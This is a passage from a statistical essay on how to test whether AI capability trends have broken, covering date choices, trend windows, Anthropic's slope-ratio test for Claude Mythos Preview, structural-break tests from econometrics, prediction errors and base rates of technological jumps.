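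It is also unclear how mixed the dates on METR's chart are. According to dprkay, the two internal models that share their dates with public ones are Model 2 and an early version of Model 3. Both are unlikely to have finished training on the exact day of a public release, so METR may have given them the release dates of closely related models. In that case, the problem mainly concerns the other internal models. The size of the bias also depends on how scores change before release. If a developer keeps improving a model after the main training run, the early score is lower than the released model's would be, which partly offsets the effect of the early date.

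An analyst can test how much the dates matter by shifting the internal models' dates later by one, two and three months and refitting the trend each time. It would be best to use training dates for the public models too, but that usually requires the developer's cooperation.

### Models withheld or delayed for safety

A developer may delay or withhold a model that does badly in safety tests. A withheld model leaves a gap in a series of public releases when the series is used to measure the pace of research, though not when it is used to track when the public gets new capabilities. These gaps are unlikely to be random, because more capable models tend to raise more safety concerns. A public series may therefore be missing some of its highest points.

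Suppose a developer gains 4 points every three months. It releases a model scoring 160 in January, withholds one scoring 164 in April, and releases one scoring 168 in July. The July model is exactly on trend when plotted by date, but an analyst who expects 4 points from each release would see a gain of 8 and suspect a break. If the developer instead delays the April model until July, its score of 164 is 4 points below the trend, even though research hasn't slowed.

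The analyst can't include a withheld model in the fit if it has no public score, but can mark its planned release date on the chart. The wait for the next record is then weaker evidence of a slowdown in research. This makes sense only for documented cases, since one could otherwise explain away any slowdown by assuming that better models exist in secret.

The safest rule is to choose the kind of date that fits the question, use it for every model before and after the suspected break, and then refit the trend using the main alternative kind of date. For Mythos Preview, an analyst who fits the trend to general release dates should also fit it to announcement dates, and should identify the record-setting models separately for each fit.

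## Choosing the trend window and the breakpoint

After choosing the models and their dates, an analyst must still decide how far back to fit the trend and where to let it bend. Both choices can change the answer a lot. In January 2026, METR fitted its updated time horizons over three windows.

| Window | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days (interval 107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
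| Since 2024 | 89 days (no interval given) | 17-fold |

If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes grew at these rates for a year, it would reach 19, 37 or 93 hours.

Much of the difference comes from the start of the window, because the models at the two ends of a fit have the most influence on its slope. METR put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November 2023 version at 3.6, so the 2023 window starts with eight months of almost no progress, which the 2024 window leaves out. Each figure is a fair average for its own period. The result becomes misleading when someone tries several windows and keeps the one that makes the latest models look most dramatic.

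METR has a decent defence against that charge. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had already pointed to 2024 as a possible start of faster growth, so o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which came out later, are a real test of that window. If an analyst had first picked 2024 in January 2026 because it gave the shortest doubling time, the same 89-day estimate would deserve less trust.

The three windows also overlap because they all include the models released since 2024. Comparing the pace before and after a given date requires fitting the two periods separately.

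### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each model, take the thinking and effort setting with the highest AECI.
2. Keep only the models that set a record for Anthropic.
3. Pick one of the remaining models as the breakpoint, and fit one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after it.
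4. Divide the later slope by the earlier slope.

Anthropic ran the test three times, once with the break at each of the three record-setting models before Mythos Preview. The card's text gives only the range of the results. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of online notes on the card, transcribes the individual slopes from the legend of Anthropic's chart. The last column below is an illustration that assumes each score has an independent error of 2 points and the breakpoint model belongs to the later line.

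| Break at | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope | Ratio | Models on the later line | Standard error of the later slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | 2 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 | 4 | 5 |

The standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2}}$$

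where $\sigma$ is the error of a single score, $t_i$ is the date of model $i$, and $\bar t$ is the average date. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are only 61 days apart, so the formula reduces to

$$\text{SE}(b) = \frac{2\sqrt{2}}{61/365} \approx 17 \text{ points per year}$$

That puts the 95% range for the steepest slope at about 34 to 101 points a year, or 2.2 to 6.4 times the earlier slope.

An error of 2 points per score is close to what Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model behind Claude Fable 5. Its 95% intervals imply errors of about 1.7 points for Mythos Preview and 2.1 for Mythos 5. These intervals may be too narrow, because Anthropic gets them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so they differ less than refits on two fresh sets of benchmarks would. If the benchmarks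 behave like independent draws from a larger pool, the spread of the refits is only $\sqrt{0.2/0.8}$, or half, of the true error. Anthropic describes no correction for this. With an error of 4 points per score, the standard error of the steepest slope doubles to 34, and 67.4 is only about 1.5 standard errors above the old pace. The slope's error could be smaller than that, though, because Anthropic tests its models on many of the same benchmarks, and errors that two models share cancel when one subtracts their scores.

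The 4.28 ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the scores. In the card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend of 13.6 points a year. If Opus 4.6 lay on that trend, the slope from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is 48 points a year, and the ratio is about 3.6. A change of less than two index points in a single score would account for the difference between 3.6 and 4.28. Adding the next record-setting model, Mythos 5, lowers the ratio even further. It came out two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher, and including it in the later line, with the break still at Opus 4.6, gives a ratio of roughly 2.3.

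(The earlier slope of 15.7 in one card and 13.6 in the next is not a slowdown. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a statistical consultant's post, points out that the Mythos Preview card set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points, and that Anthropic fixed this in the Opus 4.7 card. A mistake of that kind changes points per year but not the ratios.)

The other two ratios are steadier, but the three ratios are not separate confirmations of a speed-up, because all three later lines end at Mythos Preview. Moving the break from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 and then to Opus 4.6 adds a model to the earlier line each time, and its slope only rises from 14.8 to 15.5 to 15.7. So there was hardly any acceleration up to February 2026. If Mythos Preview had scored 5.8 points lower, the later slope from Sonnet 4.5 would fall from 29.6 to about 20, and the ratio from 2.0 to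 about 1.3. Anthropic says its trajectory bent upward in the period leading to Mythos Preview, but the bend comes almost entirely from Mythos Preview's own score.

### How a late choice of breakpoint inflates the change

Suppose a developer's scores improve by a steady 15 points a year, it releases a model every two months, and each score has a standard error of 2 points. Each release should gain 2.5 points. But the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so about 19% of releases will appear to gain at least 5 points, twice the true pace. In a series of nine models, the chance of at least one such gain is above 80%.

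An analyst who waits for such a release and then puts the breakpoint just before it will therefore find a doubling of pace in most series where nothing has changed. The arithmetic of the fit is correct, but the standard error of 17 applies to a gap picked without looking at the data, and this analyst picked the gap after seeing the data.

Anthropic's rule avoids the crudest version of this problem because it fixes the breakpoints by position and reports all three. It doesn't avoid the problem completely, because Anthropic introduced the test in the Mythos Preview card, when it already had signs that the model was unusually strong. The test might have appeared in that card anyway, but readers can't know how many unremarkable releases came out without one.

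### Tests for a break at an unknown date

Economists ran into this problem decades ago, when they asked whether growth or inflation had changed course. The simplest tool is the Chow test, which Gregory Chow published in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then two separate lines split at a given date, and checks whether the two lines reduce the errors by more than chance would:

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

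$S_1$ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, $S_2$ is the sum around the two lines, and $n$ is the number of models. The 2 is the number of extra coefficients, an intercept and a slope, and the 4 is the total number of coefficients in the two lines. With nine models, an $F$ above 5.8 would occur by chance 5% of the time. When the later line has only two models, it passes through both exactly, so there are no residuals from which to estimate its error. Chow offered a second version for such cases, which tests whether the earlier line predicts the new points.

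The 5% significance level holds only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. An analyst who tries every date and reports the largest $F$ needs a higher threshold. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) works out the theory for that case. The usual distributions fail because the break date exists only if there was a break. If there was none, the search picks the date where noise looks most like a break. For a change in one coefficient, in a large sample, the 5% threshold is 3.84 for a fixed date and nearly 9 for a date searched over the middle 70% of the sample.

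Those thresholds don't carry over to a trend line through nine models, because they assume large samples and explanatory variables that do not themselves trend. The analyst can instead simulate thousands of series with a steady trend, the real release dates and a realistic error, and run the entire procedure on each, including the selection of records and the search for a breakpoint. The share of series with a ratio at least as large as the observed one estimates the probability that a steady trend would produce a ratio that large.

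*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1998) extends the search to several breaks. The method finds the break dates that minimize the sum of squared errors, subject to a minimum length for each segment, and tests whether one more break is worth adding. This could matter for a developer whose progress sped up in both 2024 and 2026. But fitting two breaks to a series of nine models requires three lines and six coefficients, which leaves very little data for estimating the noise.

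All of these searches exclude the ends of the data, where one side of the break would have too few points, but a surprising new model is always at the end. Andrews (2003), in *End-of-Sample Instability Tests*, dealt with this by comparing the last few observations with every equally long stretch of earlier ones. With one new model, the test checks whether its residual is larger than those of its predecessors. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, but it needs a long history. Anthropic fitted its earlier trend to eight models. Even on an unchanged trend, the newest of nine models will have the largest residual one time in nine, so this comparison can't be strong evidence of a break, however far Mythos Preview is from the line.

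Sometimes an analyst has a reason for choosing a break date that doesn't come from the data. Economists have disagreed about how much such reasons should count. Perron (1989) studied whether American economic series return to a trend after a shock. He treated the crash of 1929 and the oil shock of 1973 as known break dates, and found that most of the series do return if the trend is allowed to break at those dates. Zivot and Andrews (1992) objected that Perron knew what the data looked like when he chose the dates. They let the data choose the date and applied the stricter thresholds that a search requires. This weakened the evidence for a return to trend in many of the series, but strengthened it in a few.

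Some AI breakpoints have a defence like Perron's. The first reasoning models, released in September 2024, changed how developers build models, so an analyst could have named that date as a likely break without seeing a chart. No comparable event singles out Opus 4.6, which is a candidate breakpoint only because the next model scored so high. Zivot and Andrews's objection still applies to some extent to the 2024 break, because AI has several notable events every year and an analyst who sees a bend in the trend can usually find one near it.

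### Fixing the rule and walking it forward

The easiest remedy is to write the rule down before the score is known. For example, the rule might be to fit the trend to the last 24 months of record-setting models and allow a break at the third model from the end. The exact window and breakpoint matter less than choosing them without reference to the new score.

If the score is already known, the analyst can report the result for every window and breakpoint that a reasonable person might have chosen, each with its standard error. Without the errors, a reader who sees "between 1.86 and 4.3" may settle on a midpoint of about 3, which gives half the weight to the noisiest of Anthropic's three ratios.

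Anthropic has also had some trouble applying its rule to later models. When Claude Opus 4.8 came out, Anthropic reported that the ratios were unchanged because the model set no record. Then Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, above the 161.3 of Mythos 5, but Anthropic left it out of the slope-ratio test because the two scores were statistically indistinguishable. This is statistically sensible, but the rule in the original card required only a higher score. By the same standard, Mythos 5 probably shouldn't have counted either, because it beat Mythos Preview by 2.4 points and the difference has a standard error of about 2.7. In the later card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called Opus 5 its previous frontier. These decisions show that a developer still has a lot of freedom after publishing its method, though none of them looks like an attempt to get a particular ratio.

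The walk-forward check is the most informative test to run after a single surprising model. For each earlier release, the analyst drops all later data and runs the test as if that model were the newest. If half of the earlier models also looked like breaks when they were released, the latest one is not unusual.

Anthropic describes such a check for Mythos Preview. It refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data that existed then. This is stricter than shortening the trend line while keeping today's scores, which would compare older models whose scores have had time to settle with a new model whose score may settle only after harder benchmarks appear. Anthropic also removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed, and calls it relatively stable.

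Anthropic explains the purpose of the walk-forward check, but the card doesn't report its result. A list of the ratios that earlier models would have produced on their release dates would be more informative than the three ratios for Mythos Preview. If the largest earlier ratio were 1.5, a ratio of 4.28 would be impressive despite its standard error. It would be much less surprising if an earlier model had produced a 3 and its successors had then returned to the trend line.

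Even a complete list would include only six tests for a series of nine models, because the earlier line needs at least three. On a steady trend, the latest model would have the highest of the six ratios about one time in six. The early tests are also noisier, because a line through three models is a poor estimate of the old pace. The gap between the latest ratio and the others is therefore more useful than the latest ratio's rank.

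### When a short window is better

These points favour long windows and scepticism, but an analyst can take both too far. If the pace has changed, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies, and adding more old data increases the error.

This illustration assumes a release every two months and a score error of 2 points. In one case, scores rose 14 points a year for two years, then 28 points in the past year. In the other, they rose 14 points a year for all three years.

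| Window | Average fitted slope if the pace doubled a year ago | Average fitted slope if nothing changed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | 17.8 | 14 | 0.5 |
| Last year | 28 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Last 4 months | 28 | 14 | 8.5 |

The three-year fit has the smallest standard error, but after a real break its estimate is by far the worst, at 10 points a year too low. The standard error doesn't reflect that bias. The one-year fit loses little precision if the trend hasn't changed and is right on average if it has. The four-month fit is nearly useless in both cases, and Anthropic's ratio of 4.28 comes from a two-month window.

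The best window depends on how likely it is that the pace changed, and when. For METR's data, the case for a short window is fairly good, because the data include almost two years of models after the start of 2024, and Epoch AI's comparison of curve shapes also supports an acceleration in that year. A forecaster who still used the 196-day doubling time in 2026 would be averaging in the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, when developers built models quite differently.

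No such window existed for Mythos Preview in April 2026, because the only model after the suspected break was the one that prompted the suspicion. Under the illustration's assumptions, the standard error of a slope that starts at the surprising model falls below 4 points a year only after eight months, when the line is fitted to five models.

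## Measuring how far the new model lies from the trend

Once the models, dates and window are settled, the analyst fits a line to the earlier models, extends it to the new model's date, and subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. The new model has to stay out of the fit, because a line that includes it leans towards it and hides part of the departure. If the line has intercept $a$ and slope $b$ in points per year, the residual is

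$$e = y_{\text{new}} - (a + b\,t_{\text{new}}), \qquad \text{months ahead} = \frac{12\,e}{b}$$

where $y_{\text{new}}$ is the new model's score and $t_{\text{new}}$ its date in years.

The line Anthropic fitted to eight models in the Claude Opus 4.7 card rises 13.6 AECI points a year. At that rate, Claude Mythos Preview's residual of 5.8 points equals about 5.1 months of progress (12 × 5.8 / 13.6). Opus 4.7's residual of 1.0 point equals just under a month.

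The 5.8-point residual and the slope of 13.6 points per year come from the same refit, which is later than the one that gave 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card. Dividing 5.8 by 15.7 would give 4.4 months, which matches neither card. Months are safer than points for comparing cards. If the later refit had only shrunk the scale, a residual of 5.8 points on the new scale would have been 6.7 on the old one, but 5.1 months on both. The scores also shift a little for other reasons because Anthropic reruns the whole fit for each card, though it says these shifts are well within its error bars.

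Months ahead of the trend are easy to confuse with months of progress since the last model. Forecasting AI Futures got its figure of over eight months of progress in two by multiplying the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by Anthropic's highest slope ratio, 4.28. The same post estimates a gain of about 8 points from Anthropic's chart, which it equates to roughly six months of earlier progress. Both figures include the two months of progress expected under the old trend. If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the trend line in the Opus 4.7 card, Anthropic made about seven months of progress in two, which put it five months ahead.

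### Three sources of error

A residual of 5.8 points could come from several kinds of error, including error in the model's own score. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could give more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths.

The later Claude Opus 4.8 card allows a small test of whether the choice of evaluations matters. Anthropic scored Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations instead of the 25 it had used for previous launches. On the smaller set, Mythos Preview scored 158.3 and Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, a gap of 4.2 points. The residuals in the Opus 4.7 card imply a gap of about 4.5, so the distance between these two models hardly depended on which set Anthropic used. The test is mild because the two sets probably overlap, and it can't show whether the scores of the older models that define the line would have changed.

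Models also scatter around the trend. Some training runs go better than others, and the earlier scores have measurement errors of their own. The usual estimate of this scatter is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{\text{sum of squared residuals of the earlier models}}{n-2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of earlier models. The 2 is there because the line has already used up two numbers, its height and its slope.

The line is also uncertain. It is fitted to eight noisy scores, and slightly different errors in those scores would have slightly changed its height and slope. An error in the slope makes the prediction worse the further the analyst extends the line.

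### The prediction error

Standard regression theory combines these errors into one number, the standard error of a prediction for a single new model:

$$\text{prediction error} = s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{S}}$$

Here $d$ is the time from the earlier models' average date to the new model's date, and $S$ is the sum of the squared differences between each earlier model's date and that average. The 1 accounts for the new model's own scatter, including the error in its score, $1/n$ for uncertainty in the line's height, and $d^2/S$ for uncertainty in its slope.

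As an illustration, suppose eight models came out three months apart and a ninth followed three months later, with $s = 2$ points. The average date of the eight is 1.125 years before the ninth, and $S$ is 2.625 years squared, so

$$2\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1.125^2}{2.625}} = 2\sqrt{1 + 0.125 + 0.482} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

Ordinary scatter accounts for 62% of the squared error, uncertainty in the slope for 30% and uncertainty in the height for 8%. If the ninth model had come a year after the eighth instead of three months, the prediction error would have been 3.1 points, because an error in the slope has a larger effect on predictions further ahead.

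A residual of 5.8 points is then 2.3 prediction errors. The analyst converts this to a p-value, the probability that an on-trend model would land at least this far from the line in either direction, using the Student t distribution with six degrees of freedom (eight models minus two). The p-value is about 0.06.

Two shortcuts make the result look much stronger. If the analyst uses the normal distribution, which assumes $s$ is known rather than estimated from eight models, the p-value is about 0.02. If the analyst also treats the line as exact and divides 5.8 by 2, the p-value drops to 0.004. An event that should happen about once in 16 on-trend releases then appears to happen once in 270.

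The value of $s$ matters more than anything else in the formula. The table keeps the rest of the illustration fixed.

| Scatter $s$ (points) | Prediction error | Size of a 5.8-point residual | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 4.6 errors | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 errors | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 errors | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.5 errors | 0.18 |

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic says its historical trend is steady enough that a meaningful departure should be detectable. That suggests a small $s$, and with $s = 1$ the residual would be hard to dismiss as noise.

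However, the formula assumes that the new model's score is as precise as the earlier ones, and the newest scores tend to be the least precise. If the analyst knows the measurement errors, the prediction error becomes

$$\sqrt{s^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{d^2}{S}\right) + \sigma_{\text{new}}^2 - \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ is the measurement error of the new score and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ is that of a typical earlier one. The subtraction avoids counting ordinary measurement error twice, since $s$ already includes it. With $s = 2$, an old error of 1 point and a new error of 2, the prediction error rises from 2.5 to 3.1 points, and the p-value from 0.06 to roughly 0.11.

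### The same calculation on public scores

Anthropic doesn't report $s$ for its line, so outsiders can't finish the calculation for Mythos Preview. They can do the full calculation for Claude Fable 5, the publicly released model of the same class, using Epoch AI's published scores. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, ten Anthropic models each scored higher than every earlier model from the company.

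A least-squares line through those ten rises 14.3 points a year, with a scatter of 1.2 points. It predicts 158.1 for 9 June 2026, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The residual is 4.4 points, or 3.7 months of growth at the trend rate. The basic formula gives a prediction error of 1.4 points, so the residual is 3.1 times the prediction error, with a p-value of about 0.014.

That probably overstates the surprise. Epoch AI's intervals imply a measurement error of about 2.0 points for Fable 5 and 1.1 for a typical predecessor. Correcting for this unequal precision raises the prediction error to 2.1 points, which reduces the residual to about two prediction errors. This is close to the illustration's result, although the scale, list of models and date all differ. The evidence isn't independent of Anthropic's, since the two models are closely related and the indices share some data.

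The scatter may also underestimate the noise, because a list of record-setting models leaves out disappointing releases, and because errors shared by neighbouring models can put them on a neat line in the wrong place. To allow for this when predicting the next record-setting model from any developer, Epoch AI adds Student t scatter around each of the 500 lines from its resampled versions of the index and takes the middle 90% of the results as its range.

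For a record on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI's line predicts 165.3, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. The basic formula, applied to the same 13 records, gives an interval from 162.9 to 167.7, a little more than half as wide. The correct width may be somewhere between the two. Epoch AI's interval could be too wide because the resampling adds measurement noise to scores that already contain some.

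Epoch AI's interval also extends 5.5 points above the line but only 3.3 below it. The basic formula doesn't capture this asymmetry because it treats high and low surprises as equally likely. One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that the benchmark curves flatten at the top, where a small gain in the percentage score translates into many index points. Anthropic's interval for Claude Opus 5 is also wider on the high side, extending 5.2 points above the estimate and 4.1 below it. A score above the trend is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of a departure from it than a score equally far below.

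### Many releases make a surprise likely

Analysts rarely choose a model at random and then check whether it lies on the trend. They see a stream of releases and investigate the one that stands out. If each on-trend release has a 6% chance of looking this surprising, the chance that at least one of ten independent releases does so is

$$1 - (1-0.06)^{10} \approx 46\%$$

Ten releases accumulate quickly. Epoch AI lists seven from Anthropic alone between February and July 2026. An analyst who would have investigated a surprising model from any leading developer should count all of those developers' releases, including the ones nobody wrote about.

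If only high scores would have attracted attention, the chance of a score this far above the trend is about 3% per release, and the chance of at least one among ten releases is 26%. This is still far above the 3% that someone might quote after looking only at Mythos Preview.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm near 5% across ten releases, the analyst can declare a break only when a release's p-value is 0.005 or lower. In the illustration, a model would have to land about 11 points from the line, or almost ten months ahead of or behind the trend. Mythos Preview falls well short of that, but so would many real breaks, because a developer whose pace doubles gains only a few extra points by its next release. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding when to announce that the trend has broken, but much less useful for deciding when to start watching closely.

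The 46% figure assumes that releases are independent, but models compared with the same trend line are not. If the line is too low by chance, every later model will tend to look high. False surprises therefore cluster, so ten releases in a row with no false surprises are somewhat more likely than the formula suggests. Two high scores in a row, both measured against the same old line, are also weaker confirmation than they look.

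### How little one model moves an unbroken line

Suppose the analyst now adds the new model to the others and refits a single straight line. The slope changes by

$$\Delta b = e\;\frac{d/S}{1 + \dfrac{1}{n} + \dfrac{d^2}{S}}$$

with the same symbols as before. In the illustration,

$$\Delta b = 5.8 \times \frac{1.125/2.625}{1.607} \approx 1.5 \text{ points per year}$$

so a slope of 13.6 rises to about 15.1, or 11%. The new model has more influence than any other point except the first, because it is at the end of the line, but eight earlier models still hold the line down. To double the slope on its own, the ninth model would have to score 51 points above the trend.

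Adding the new model to the fit also moves the line toward that model, which reduces the residual from 5.8 points to 3.6. The analyst should therefore calculate the residual before refitting.

The same score implies a much larger change if the fit allows a breakpoint. In the next table, the eight earlier models lie exactly on the 13.6-point trend and the ninth scores 5.8 points above it. Each row shows a line fitted to a different number of the latest models. The standard errors assume each score has an error of 2 points.

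| Models on the line | Slope (points per year) | Ratio to the old slope | Standard error of the slope | Rise in slope, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | 36.8 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Last 3 | 25.2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| Last 4 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| All 9 | 15.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

All the ratios come from the same residual of 5.8 points. When the line is fitted to only two models, released three months apart, that residual adds 23 points a year to the slope. With more models, the line must also pass near older scores on the old trend, so the residual adds less. The last column hardly changes across the three broken lines. A ratio of 2.7 is no stronger evidence of a faster pace here than a ratio of 1.5, because its error is larger in nearly the same proportion. This is largely why Anthropic's ratios for Mythos Preview range from 1.86 to 4.3.

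Fitting a single line to all nine scores assumes a constant pace, so the new model changes the estimated slope only slightly. Fitting a line with a breakpoint assumes that the models before the break are irrelevant to the current pace, so the new model largely determines the slope after it. If the advance was a level shift, both slopes are wrong, and progress continues at 13.6 points a year from a line 5.8 points higher. Reporting an 11% acceleration therefore means assuming that there was no break, and reporting a ratio of 2.7 means assuming that the slope changed.

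## Setting the chance of a break before the result is known

The chance that a surprising score comes from a break in the trend depends partly on how often such trends break. Suppose that 3% of on-trend releases score as high as the new model by chance, and that half of all breaks produce a score that high. If 4% of releases bring a break, then 40 of every 1,000 do, and 20 of those score that high. About 29 of the other 960 do too, so only 41% of the surprising scores come from breaks. If 10% of releases brought a break, the share would be 65%.

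The hazard rate is the assumed probability of a break per release or per year. Past technologies and AI's short history offer some guidance on what rate to assume before seeing a score.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts collected cases of abrupt technological progress to help judge whether AI might advance abruptly. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, measures each jump in years of earlier progress:

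$$\text{jump} = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here $y$ is the level reached, $t$ is the date in years, and $r$ is the past rate of progress per year. Suppose the last data point, five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been 2 units a year, and a new invention reaches 800 units. At the past rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years.

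AI Impacts examined 38 trends from 21 case studies, including ship size, bridge spans and explosives. It called a jump robust if a researcher judged that the jump clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

| Size of jump | Jumps found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 10 years or more, robust | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, robust | 14 | 12 of 38 |

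On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of 100 years or more. If the other jumps were spread across the trends in the same way, about 2% of data points would be robust jumps of ten years or more, and about 9% would be jumps of that size, robust or not.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions through questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes (AI Impacts, 2019). It warns that this heavily skews the collection towards large jumps, and treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound.

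The count also depends on the curve the researchers expected each trend to follow. Two measures of Royal Navy warship size contribute 17 of the 88 jumps if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth, which steepens towards a fixed date. An analyst who applies the 9% figure to AI therefore also accepts the decision to treat some smooth accelerations as a series of jumps.

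A bigger difficulty is that AI Impacts looked for much larger jumps than the ones at issue here. Claude Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's trend, less than a twentieth of the smallest jump in the table. AI Impacts found no jump of ten years or more in either of its two AI trends, which were chess ratings and error rates in an image-recognition contest. But Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that one chess result in 2008 was four years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts did not count that result as a jump, though its lead was more than nine times Mythos Preview's.

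The chance of a break also depends on the type of measure. The ECI seems closest to what AI Impacts calls a product performance proxy, a measure of roughly what a product is for. The investigation covered six of these and found two jumps of ten years or more, neither of them large. It found 73 such jumps in the 16 trends in single features of products, such as a ship's size. If the same holds for AI, a broad index should break less often than a measure of one narrow skill.

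The investigation offers more useful evidence on whether a jump tends to bring a new rate of progress. In 1987 a new superconductor raised the record temperature by 140 years' worth of progress, and the rate rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its trend, but apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change of rate, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

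An analyst needs the reverse proportion, the share of jumps that come with a change of rate, and this is less clear. Of the 20 trends with a jump, 14 (70%) had a change of rate at at least one of their jumps. But if each of those 14 trends had only one such jump, only 14 of the 88 jumps (16%) came with a change of rate. So these data leave a wide range for how much of the probability of a break should go to a slope change.

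### AI's own record

AI has had one widely accepted industry-wide break since 2023, the acceleration of 2024. Epoch AI's two lists, for reasoning and non-reasoning models, contain 23 record-setting models up to 1 September 2026. One break in 23 records gives a hazard rate of about 4% per record.

Other ways of counting give different rates. On a single list for all models, only 18 of the 23 are records. An analyst can also count each developer's own records. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI and Anthropic have 14 each and Google has 11.

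| What one counts | Breaks | Records | Rate per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records on Epoch AI's two lists | 1 | 23 | 4% |
| Records on one combined list | 1 | 18 | 6% |
| Developers' own records, with a break at OpenAI only | 1 | 39 | 3% |
| The same, with a break at Anthropic in late 2025 | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| The same, with a break at Google too | 3 | 39 | 8% |

The case for a break at Anthropic is fairly good. METR estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up, and The Indian Express gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. But the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR adds other developers' models, according to the website Globaia. Infobae reports that METR also cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement.

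Google's series is harder to classify. The highest Epoch AI score among its models rose about 17 points a year from December 2023 to January 2025. It then rose 8.4 points in ten weeks with the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 9 points a year from then to August 2026. This looks more like a level shift followed by slower progress than an acceleration.

An analyst judging Mythos Preview should leave Anthropic's late-2025 break out of the count. Much of the evidence for that break comes from Mythos Preview and its successors, so including it would use the same scores twice, once to set the hazard rate and again to test for a break. The newest records pose a similar problem. Globaia lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November 2026, but it is not yet clear whether that score is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, and adding it to the list as an ordinary record would assume the answer.

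Counting each benchmark separately makes breaks look very common. Epoch AI found the 2024 acceleration in three of the four metrics it tested: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. It could have missed a break in the fourth, WeirdML, which had only about a year of earlier data. The three breaks probably share a cause, so they are better treated as one event measured three times. Assuming 15 records per series, three breaks in 60 records would be 5%, which is close to one in 23 but looks more precise than it is. An analyst could also count the same event as two industry-wide breaks, because Epoch AI dates it to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's measure.

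Each of these rates depends on one to three events. For one break in 23 independent records, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 22%. Laplace's rule of succession, a traditional correction for small samples, adds one imaginary record with a break and one without, which gives (1 + 1) / (23 + 2), or 8%. Any rate from 3% to 8% per record is defensible, and the data can't narrow that range much.

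A rate per record also assumes that breaks become more frequent when records do. GPT-4 held the top ECI score for about a year, and the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. In *The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year**, the median stay at the top since then is about seven weeks. If breaks depend more on the time spent on research than on the number of releases, a yearly rate is better. One break in about 3.5 years is $\lambda \approx 0.29$ a year, and the chance of at least one break during a wait of $T$ years is

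$$h = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}$$

This gives 3.8% for a seven-week wait, almost the same as the rate per record, and 25% for a wait as long as GPT-4's. So the choice hardly matters at the recent pace of releases but matters a lot after a long gap.

### When the rate should be higher

The hazard rate can vary between releases. A new training method may allow improvements that the old one could not, as seems to have happened with reasoning models in 2024. A developer's first model in a larger size tier may improve sharply because of the extra computing power. Heavy use of AI in research could raise the rate for a longer period, since each better model might speed up work on the next.

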